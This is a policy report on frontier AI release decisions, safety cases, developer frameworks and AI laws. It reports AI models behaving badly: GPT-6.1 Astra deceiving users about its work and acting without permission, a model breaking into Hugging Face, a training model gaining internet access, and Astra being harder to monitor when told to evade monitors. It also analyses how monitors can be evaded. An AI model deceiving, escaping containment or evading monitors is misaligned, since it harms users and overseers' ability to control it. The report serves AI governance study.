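OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical ability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

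Adding this clause was the most legitimate of the four revisions. OpenAI wrote it when, by its own account, its models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also stated the exception in advance, which is much better than inventing one when a competitor overtakes it.

Any later adjustment under the clause would need to pass the test separately. OpenAI would decide whether the overall risk had increased, and the clause does not require an independent reviewer. A developer could also make the adjustment after learning that its own model had failed the original standard. Staying slightly more careful than its rival would prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but the rival would still influence how careful OpenAI had to be.

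OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models, and the protections on them, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't specify that this ordinary judgement needs the public acknowledgement required by the clause. Google DeepMind likewise considers whether similar models are already available with weaker safeguards, and its framework doesn't require its own safeguards to be stronger than theirs. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could let standards fall across the industry.

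#### Anthropic's pause commitment

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic could deploy a model that was far enough from the relevant thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place. Otherwise, the company had committed not to train or deploy the model. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own.

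Some commitments to delay remain. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will also delay until its own protections are at least as good.

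These commitments apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help design a novel biological weapon wouldn't trigger either one unless it also crossed that threshold. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to do so, as it would be without a policy.

Anthropic added several duties in return, which require it to explain more but don't oblige it to stop. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the danger other developers already pose, the board and the trust have to approve the report.

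The evidence on timing is mixed. Anthropic wrote that the competitive situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it didn't remove the commitment in the middle of a pause. But only two weeks earlier, it had said that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached the entry-level research threshold. The new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, though Anthropic itself suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. It then revised the policy four more times by 8 July. Anthropic dated and explained the revisions, but an outsider trying to predict the rule for the next model would have had little time to rely on any version.

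#### OpenAI's rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. That was a good plan because it would have set the rules for an extremely dangerous model before the company had one. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

OpenAI did not announce the rewrite of its safety framework until 18 August, eleven days after it said it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said its models were now approaching or reaching levels that were only hypothetical in the framework. It described the accompanying safety measures as a general tightening, not just a response to the Hugging Face break-in.

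The known changes to its safety rules make OpenAI's work harder. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI now requires continuous monitoring when it trains models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It wasn't running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training.

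Tightening the rules this late was far better than leaving them unchanged. But the rewritten framework could also loosen some rules, such as the old one about halting development, and nobody outside OpenAI can check until OpenAI publishes it. OpenAI described the safeguards it required for Astra in the same post that declared the model Critical. It may have settled on them earlier, but outsiders learned of the standard and of OpenAI's claim to have met it at the same time.

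### Should a safety rule bend?

The companies make two arguments for flexible rules. The simpler one is that they are still learning which tests and safeguards work best. A test written two years ago may measure the wrong thing, and a list of required safeguards may leave out better ones. Anthropic found that evaluating models every three months pushed its staff to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. Staff who have to follow an outdated rule will spend time on compliance that they could have spent on reducing the danger.

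The other argument is that one company's restraint may not reduce the total risk from AI, because that risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses and the others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast the field moves. The careful company may also lose its influence over governments and the money, staff and advanced models it needs for safety research. On this view, keeping a promise to pause could make the world more dangerous, and a responsible company shouldn't make promises that could have that effect. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed similar concerns.

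Critics reply that a safety rule matters most when it is hard to follow. If a company can drop its promise to pause once rivals get close, the promise only covers cases in which the company would probably have acted safely anyway. Competition was also foreseeable. Anthropic already had well-funded rivals when it made its commitment in 2023, so their existence was not new information by 2026.

Some critics think the frameworks were never strong enough to constrain much. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearer and better organised, but objected that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally didn't state how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards.

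There is strong evidence that companies keep learning. Astra saturated a benchmark, OpenAI misjudged a model's ability to escape, and Anthropic has repeatedly had to repair its definition of automated research. This justifies updating tests between models, but not choosing them after the results are in. Anthropic's board may be too slow to approve every new test, but its staff could deposit a dated copy of each test with an outside body on the morning they start testing. This would take very little time and leave them free to use a different test for the next model.

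The evidence on competition is weaker. A company that paused for a long time could lose its position to rivals. But OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, although it acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. This shows that a leading company can hold back somewhat without losing its position, but not what would happen if it stopped for a year while its competitors continued.

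If a company loses its lead by pausing, whether the world becomes less safe depends on how careful the company is compared with those that overtake it, and on how much its safety work helps everyone else. Anthropic's first place in the scoring study gives some support to its case, but a score of 34% for written commitments is weak evidence for such a large claim. Every developer also has a reason to believe that it is the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none of them will pause.

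A flexible rule can still constrain a developer, so critics overstate their case when they say it constrains nothing. OpenAI paused work when it couldn't rule out the Critical level, though it could have revised that threshold instead. Anthropic says its earlier policy led teams to finish safety work they would otherwise have struggled to prioritise. A company that can change a rule still has to write the change down and defend it, which takes time and exposes the company to criticism. But Anthropic's pause commitment supports the critics on the hardest cases, because the company withdrew the commitment before having to pause.

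A company that takes both arguments seriously could keep its promise to pause and state the exceptions in advance. For example, it might promise to stop unless a competitor with an equally dangerous model continued, and let an outside body decide whether that had happened. OpenAI's clause on rivals and Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay include part of this arrangement, but each company decides for itself whether its competitors' actions justify continuing.

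## What a record of a release decision contains

When a developer can depart from its own rules, outsiders need to know why it released a model in order to judge the decision. A justification record is meant to give that reason. Some laws now require a report on each model, but an accurate report can still omit why the model was released.

### Reasons and rationalisations

A reason affected a decision if the company would have decided differently without it. A rationalisation is an argument that someone writes to defend a choice they made on other grounds, and it may be true. Suppose Birch, the imaginary developer that sets no limits, releases a model because a rival is launching on Thursday, and then writes that its filters block 95% of harmful requests. That may well be true, but if Birch would also have released the model at 80%, the figure did not affect the decision.

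The date a record was written is some evidence of whether it gives the real reasons for a release, but doesn't prove it. An engineer can honestly write down on Friday why she voted on Monday to release a model, and a company can prepare an excuse before the meeting. Reasons written after the decision deserve more suspicion, and courts are often wary of them, because their author already knows which decision they have to support.

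A decision can also have two reasons, each strong enough alone. For example, Birch may have trusted its filters enough to release without any pressure from a rival, and feared the rival enough to release with worse filters. Taking away either reason would leave the decision unchanged, so the simple test would count neither as a reason. A record can avoid this by stating which reasons would have been enough by themselves.

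The likelihood ratio that Kaur applies to test results also works for documents. Suppose Birch's staff could write a persuasive memo for 95% of acceptable models and for 90% of dangerous ones. A reader who started at even odds and found the memo persuasive should still put the chance of danger at about 49%. To be stronger evidence that the model is acceptable, the memo has to contain things that Birch would have struggled to write about a dangerous model.

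The table shows what Alder might write if it decided to sell a model that had exceeded its limit on hacking tasks.

| Entry | Alder's record |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Hold back any model that solves more than 20 of 100 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. An outside body has held the full text since 3 March. |
| Results | Two complete runs, with 31 and 33 tasks solved. A third run crashed, and its partial log is attached. |
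| Deviations | Alder replaced four tasks on 9 May, before any run, because their answers had appeared online. |
| Decision | Sell the model to 40 vetted security firms and nobody else. This overrides the criterion. |
| Alternatives | General release, a two-month delay for retraining, or no release, with the reasons for rejecting each. |
| Dissent | The head of red teaming wanted the delay, because thieves often steal customers' passwords. Her own text follows, with the reply. |
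| Remaining risk | A thief uses a firm's account before Alder notices. Alder expects to notice within a day but hasn't tested this. |
| Decision-maker | The chief executive, by name, on a three-to-two recommendation from the safety group. |
| Dates | Decision on 24 June, record finished on 25 June. Alder had promised customers a launch date on 2 June. |
| Conditions for lapse | Theft of any account, any new tool for the model, or 24 December. Sales then stop until Alder makes a new decision. |

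The dates are the most awkward entry in Alder's record, because the company promised customers a launch three weeks before it decided to release the model. Companies do cancel launches, so the promise doesn't prove that the decision was a sham. But a reader who knows about it will look much harder at Alder's untested belief that it would notice a theft within a day.

Dissent and rejected alternatives are the entries a company is most tempted to leave out of the record. If the head of red teaming writes her own objection, her colleagues can't soften it in a summary. If the record omits the alternatives, a reader sees only the argument for the option the company chose. For example, selling a model to only 40 firms looks cautious compared with a general release, but less so compared with a two-month delay.

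Alder could still invent all of this, but it would be hard because each entry has to match something outside the document, such as the deposited criterion, the run logs, the customers' emails or the memory of an employee who lost the argument.

### The documents developers already write

Developers and researchers use several kinds of document to explain why a model is safe enough to release. A capability report describes what the model can do and whether it has crossed a threshold. A safeguards report describes the protections and how well they work. The people deciding whether to release the model use both reports, but the public often sees only a summary.

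| Form | Subject and timing | What it records | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | One model, published at release | Tests, safeguards and the developer's conclusions | Rejected options and dissent |
| Capability or safeguards report | One model, before the decision | Whether it crossed a threshold, and how well protections work | The decision itself and any commercial reasons for it |
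| Anthropic's Risk Report | All of the company's models, every three to six months | Whether the benefits of the models justify their risks | The choice the company faced on a particular release day |
| Safety case | One system in a stated setting | A claim that it is safe enough, the argument and the evidence | Why the company wanted to release it, and who disagreed |

System cards are most informative about results, but they may not tell readers which dangers the developer considered and set aside. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers adopt system cards unevenly and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

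Anthropic's Risk Report can cover the combined risk from several models that would each look tolerable alone, a risk that the other documents miss. But because it comes out on its own schedule, a reader may have to reconstruct a release decision from a system card published in one month and a Risk Report published in another. An easy fix would be to add two pages to each system card that list the decision-maker, the options, any dissent and the conditions under which the decision would lapse.

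### How a safety case works

A safety case must include both test results and an explanation of why they are enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives state what "safe enough" means, and the arguments connect the evidence to those objectives. The scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds, including who can use the system and with which safeguards. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against release.

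In a safety case, a developer has to show that it followed its own safety framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. That explanation has to include a defense of the framework's thresholds.

In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues require a model to have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, confirming this by waiting would take about 30 million years without such an event. A company can't test for that directly, so they argue instead that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause the harm, with an allowance for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

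In a smaller example, Alder wants to release a model to the public with a monitor that suspends the accounts of people who use the model for hacking.

**Claim.** Fewer than 2% of amateurs who try to build a complete attack with the model will finish before Alder suspends them.

**Argument.** A complete attack takes at least 20 forbidden answers, and the monitor has a 20% chance of catching each one. The chance of getting all 20 without being caught is therefore 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%.

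**Evidence.** Experts worked through past attacks and found none that needed fewer than 20 forbidden answers. In a test, 1,000 people each obtained one forbidden answer in their own way, and the monitor caught 200 of them.

The claim can be badly wrong even if both pieces of evidence are sound. Suppose the monitor reacts to how people phrase things. Someone whose phrasing gets past it once will probably get past it every time. In the extreme case, the monitor catches one person in five at the first answer and never catches the other four. The test would still show 200 catches in 1,000, but 80% of attackers would finish.

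This rebuttal defeats the case even if every measurement is correct, because it challenges the assumption that the 20 chances of being caught are independent. Having more people collect one answer each wouldn't help, but Alder could respond by having each person try to collect all 20 answers and counting how many succeed.

Safety engineers often draw these arguments as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom, which makes a missing step easier to find. One published case for a frontier AI system attached evidence to the claim that the system posed "no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument in between. If Alder did that, readers would see "the monitor caught 200 of 1,000" underneath "fewer than 2% will finish", with no stated assumption to question.

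### The complaint from safety engineering

That example comes from *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but neglected much of the practice. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. In industries like this, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly write about safety cases that developers assemble after training to justify a release.

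Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the argument. They think an AI developer who tests a finished model, finds nothing wrong and calls it safe is relying on much weaker evidence. They also object to making a separate safety case for each stage, because a choice made early in training can create a danger that appears only in use.

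Their criticism weakens one of the main arguments for using safety cases, which is that nuclear power and aviation have long used them. If AI developers leave out the parts that those industries rely on, that history does little to support the reduced version. The history isn't conclusive anyway, since Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

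AI developers have to rely on testing more than aircraft engineers do, because engineers understand why a wing holds, whereas nobody can fully predict which abilities a training run will produce. But AI developers also make choices that a through-life case would cover. They decide whether to remove dangerous biology from the training data, and whether to adopt a design that performs better but reasons in a way that people can't read. Feakins and colleagues want managers to consider the risk of such a design before anyone builds the system.

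Their worked example lists evidence such as an "X%" fall in harmful output but leaves out the hardest part, which is how large X would have to be. A developer could fill in the whole tree and still need a criterion for deciding whether the numbers were good enough.

The two approaches also conflict over revision. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to change as engineers learn, and they object to turning its arguments into fixed standards, but a criterion has to stay fixed. A developer can have both if it keeps an unaltered, dated copy of the safety case from the day it makes the decision and marks every change made afterward. Otherwise, the safety case will gradually fill up with reasons that nobody had at the time of the decision.

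Established practice also requires a named "risk owner" for the risk that remains. Engineers list the steps they took to reduce the risk, and the owner decides whether to accept the rest or spend more on reducing it. In Britain, the owner has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Companies can treat all of this as a paperwork exercise, which engineers call "paper safety". The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft is a notorious example.

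### Reconstructing the decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published more about Astra than companies usually do about a release, so Astra is a good test of how much of a release decision an outsider can retrace. In the table, "documented" means that a dated public text shows the step itself. "Asserted" means that OpenAI reports the step without giving readers enough information to check it, and "missing" means that OpenAI does not appear to have published it.

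| Link in the decision | Status | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the Critical threshold | Documented | Framework of April 2025 |
| Finding that Critical could not be ruled out | Documented | Announcement of 7 August, which called it preliminary |
| Results behind that finding | Asserted | "Strong enough performance" |
| Paused work and extra monitoring | Asserted | OpenAI's account of 18 August |
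| Critical designation | Documented | Post of 1 September, with descriptions of the tests |
| Level of protection that would be enough | Missing | The phrase "sufficiently minimize", without a figure |
| Claim that the safeguards reached that level | Asserted | A refusal rate of 91.5% and other tests |
| Rejected options and dissent | Missing | |
| Safety Advisory Group's advice, and who approved the release | Missing | |
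| Limited first release | Documented | Launch announcement of 3 September |
| What would have stopped the wider release | Missing | |

The record is strongest in its early steps. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the August announcement, in which OpenAI stressed that it had not yet classified the model as Critical. The company therefore publicly committed itself to an uncertain finding when it could have waited for a clearer one.

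There is also fair evidence that this finding affected OpenAI's precautions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several precautions with different causes. OpenAI had already stopped some work in its research clusters immediately after the Hugging Face break-in. After 7 August it began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, having previously required this only for certain training and evaluation. Because the new rule covered Astra and followed the finding, the finding is a plausible reason for it. The two-week pause in some training is harder to attribute, since OpenAI names both the break-in and Astra as developments behind its slowdown and doesn't say whether either alone would have been enough.

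The record is much weaker for the period between 7 August and 1 September, when someone must have concluded that OpenAI could release a Critical model. The first release came only two days after the model was publicly designated Critical. That is too little time to build and test a new set of safeguards, so OpenAI must have done most of that work, and probably made much of the decision, before outsiders knew about the designation.

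OpenAI had also promised in August to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's hacking abilities before deployment. A full record would include their findings and the dates OpenAI received them, because a finding that arrived after the decision can't have been a reason for it.

OpenAI put part of the remaining risk on record by disclosing that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) calls this decline in monitorability substantial. But OpenAI says in the system card that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

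That is an argument a reader can dispute. For instance, a model that breaks rules less often but hides its reasoning better when it does could be more or less dangerous, depending on the size of each change. A complete record would also name the person who accepted this risk. Someone who read only the launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, would have seen the model described as the world's "most intelligent and aligned".

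Astra's first release limited both who could use the model and its advanced hacking functions, but only the limit on hacking functions lasted. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the announcement that Astra would go to "a limited set of organizations" that day and to all paying ChatGPT users over the coming days. About a week later, a second OpenAI post, also titled *GPT‑6 Astra*, listed the model as available in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and its interface for developers.

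Releasing a model to a small group of users for a few days could be a safety check or just a way to avoid overloading the servers. Outsiders could tell which it was if OpenAI had stated beforehand what it would look for during that time and what would make it stop the rollout.

### When a model is held back

By late September, OpenAI had decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor, as it wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. She also said it was worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

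These are specific reasons from a named senior official, which is more than OpenAI published about the approval of Astra. But the interview is a limited record because it doesn't include scores showing how much worse the model was, or a pass mark showing how much worse was too much.

OpenAI's leaders also gave different reasons for the decision. Jain cited safety. According to thezvi, chief executive Sam Altman treated it on television as ordinary business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Both explanations can be true, since customers dislike an assistant that lies about its work. But if the model was too unreliable to sell, the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a dangerous model that customers wanted. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

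OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company withdrew a model and what it changed before restoring limited access. OpenAI had trained the model for long tasks and given it to some of its own staff, but the model failed in ways that the existing tests had missed. After withdrawing it, OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control.

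Developers have less reason to publish when they hold a model back. There are no customers to inform, and a detailed account of deception in the laboratory attracts bad press. Existing duties may not cover such a model either. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

Records of models that were held back would be unusually informative. OpenAI released Astra and held back 6.1. If it published both models' scores on the same tests of honesty and permission, readers could see roughly where it set the limit for release. Records of released models alone would show only results that OpenAI found acceptable.

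OpenAI hopes to train further versions from the same base model. If one of them passes, it will have done so after an earlier version failed, so its record should include the results for 6.1 and explain what OpenAI changed in between.

### Records of decisions before release

Some of the largest risks arise before a company decides whether to release a model, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. In late September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that developers would write before reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

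The guidelines include several entries from Alder's table. Staff would write "pre-mortems", in which they imagine that the training run has gone wrong and explain how. OpenAI lists these under dissent. The developer would set out the remaining risks. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any one could veto the run. The executives in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

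Other parts of the guidelines protect the evidence. The Indian Express reports that developers would store transcripts of their agents' actions in a form nobody could later alter, and would set limits in advance on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. A run would pause automatically if a serious alert went unacknowledged for too long.

OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Safety engineers have a similar complaint about long lists, which is that a developer can carry out every measure without arguing that the measures are jointly enough.

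The guidelines address part of that complaint by moving the case earlier, into training. They don't address the objection to separate cases, because a case made for training supports few conclusions about a release unless someone carries its assumptions forward. If the training case relies on a sandbox (a sealed computing environment), its argument no longer holds once employees start using the model outside one.

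OpenAI's account of 18 November comes closer to describing a connected process. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet know how well the model behaves. As access to the model widens, OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software. The record therefore needs a different argument at each stage, and a pass at one stage can't simply carry over to the next.

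OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so an outsider can't tell from the post which ones the group must review. The post describes the process in general but doesn't include a record for any particular model.

Records of training need to list the conditions under which a safety case lapses, as an incident at OpenAI shows. On 20 September, a model in training used a gap in the company's network settings to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Any safety case that relied on the model being unable to reach the internet would have failed that day. If the safety case had listed internet access as a condition for lapse, the staff on duty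 would not have needed to debate whether to stop.

Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since suggested an even earlier check, in which all developers would demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Under such a rule, Astra's developer would have had to address the decline in Astra's monitorability in the next model's record before training that model.

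### What a developer may keep secret

A complete record of Astra's release would include instructions for breaking into a browser. OpenAI has good reason to withhold these until the browser's makers have fixed the flaws and users have installed the update. It also has good reason to withhold test questions about weapons and the exact phrasing that gets past a monitor, since these could also help someone do harm.

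Trade secrecy is a weaker reason than security for withholding parts of the record. It can justify leaving training methods and unreleased products out of the public version, where rivals would see them, but it rarely justifies hiding them from an outside auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Neither reason justifies withholding the pass mark, the date of the decision or the name of the person who made it, since these can be embarrassing but are of very little use to an attacker.

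The record should therefore be tiered. The public gets the criterion, the main results, the decision, the remaining risk and the conditions under which the decision lapses. Auditors get the full text, including internal objections, and specialists with security clearance get the details of weapons and working attacks. The objections may need to be withheld from the public because employees who expect to see theirs in a newspaper may stop writing them down. The public version could instead give the number of objections and their subjects. The company could deposit the full record on the day of the decision, as it would a sealed test plan, to prevent later editing.

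Each redaction should be marked, with the type of information removed, the reason, and a date for reconsidering it. A browser flaw, for example, may need to stay secret for only a few weeks. Readers also need to know whether the conclusion depends on the redacted material, because they can't assess a safety case without its main evidence.

OpenAI accepted some of these conditions in November 2026, when it agreed to let four outside organisations work with its confidential material. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI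 formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

These redaction rules are good because a company gains less from hiding something when readers know that something is hidden. But the rules apply only to what the assessors find. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what the assessors can receive, depending on the evaluation: copies of models from different points in training, source code, data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with the staff responsible. This is excellent material for checking whether a safety claim is true.

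OpenAI's arrangement with assessors is less useful for finding out why the company made a decision than for checking whether a safeguard works. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations involved seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. For now, an assessor would have trouble discovering that the company had settled on a launch date before anyone tested a safeguard.

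## What laws and regulators require

OpenAI agreed to let the outside assessors in, but another developer could refuse. Several laws now require developers to decide some things in advance and record others. The most important are the European Union's AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose models, and three American state laws: California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53; New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315.

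A law can itself set the criterion a product must meet. European emissions rules, for example, limit a new diesel car to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. None of the laws in this section sets a criterion for the most capable AI models; they either make the developer set its own or only require it to disclose what it did. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further for medical devices that use AI, because it can agree on the criterion with the manufacturer before testing.

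| Instrument | Covers | To fix beforehand | To write down | Readers | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9(8) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Metrics and thresholds for testing | Technical file with dated, signed test reports | Authorities; sometimes an outside certifier | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
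| AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Risk tiers or other acceptance criteria | Model report, with reasons for proceeding | The Commission's AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | The same | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Developers of very large models, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Thresholds of the developer's choice | Framework, release report, reasons for material changes | The public; a state office for internal risks | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
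| RAISE Act | The same | The same | The same, plus a disclosure statement | The public; a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | The same | The same | The same, plus an annual audit report | The public; auditors; state officials | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 2028 |
| FDA change control plan | Makers of AI medical devices who apply for one | Planned changes, tests and acceptance criteria | The plan, and a record of each change | The FDA, before authorisation and at inspections | Selling the changed device becomes unlawful | December 2022 |

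### Prior thresholds in the AI Act

Article 9(8) of the AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty to set test criteria in advance. Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applicants, scores people for credit or watches students for cheating during exams.

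The article requires an appropriate threshold but gives no figure, so the maker of an exam monitor would have to choose one. It might decide that the monitor may falsely accuse no more than one honest student in 1,000, with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, showing this would take tests on about 3,000 honest students without a false accusation. The maker could instead choose a limit of one in 50, which would take about 150. An authority that objected to that limit would have to argue that it was inappropriate for an exam.

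The article also doesn't require the provider to submit its threshold to anyone before testing, so in this report's terms it requires pre-specification but not pre-registration. The provider has to keep test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, in a technical file that authorities can demand. An inspector can therefore see when someone signed a report, but may have to take the provider's word that the threshold in it is the original one.

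Providers were due to comply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as exam monitoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 9(8) applies only to systems with a high-risk purpose, so it doesn't cover a general-purpose model such as Astra unless someone builds the model into one of those systems.

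### Reasons for proceeding under the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers have to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk" and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these requirements. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign have to show in another way that they comply with the Act.

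A signatory must describe in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It normally does this by defining tiers of dangerous ability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can already do. The signatory must also leave a safety margin and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

The Code lets each developer decide where to set its tiers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary company, shows what a fairly precise tier could look like. A model reaches its hacking tier if it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, which an evaluator could test. But METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers. Another signatory could set the same tier at 80 hours if it could justify the choice. METR also notes that the example's safeguards may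 not be sufficient for its tiers, and that some of its other tier descriptions don't explain how to measure the ability.

The Code has stricter requirements for recording reasons. Each model report must explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail, and how the company decided to proceed, including any influence from outsiders. These requirements cover several entries in Alder's record of its decision to sell a hacking model to 40 firms. The Code doesn't specifically require the report to include rejected alternatives or the text of a colleague's dissent.

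The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gets the report by the time the developer puts the model on the European market. The public may get only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Some of what is missing from Astra's public record, such as the level of protection OpenAI considered sufficient, may therefore be in a report that only officials can read.

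Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models itself, require stronger safeguards, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines. It could fine a company with €20 billion in annual turnover up to €600 million. OpenAI released Astra a month after these powers took effect. Developers don't need the Commission to approve a model report before release, so a developer can submit its reasons for releasing the model on launch day.

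### California makes a developer's own rules binding

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define thresholds for dangerous abilities, apply safeguards, and review both when deciding whether to release a model.

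The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in a particular way, such as by giving expert-level help with a weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. But the law doesn't specify how likely such a disaster has to be before a developer must hold a model back.

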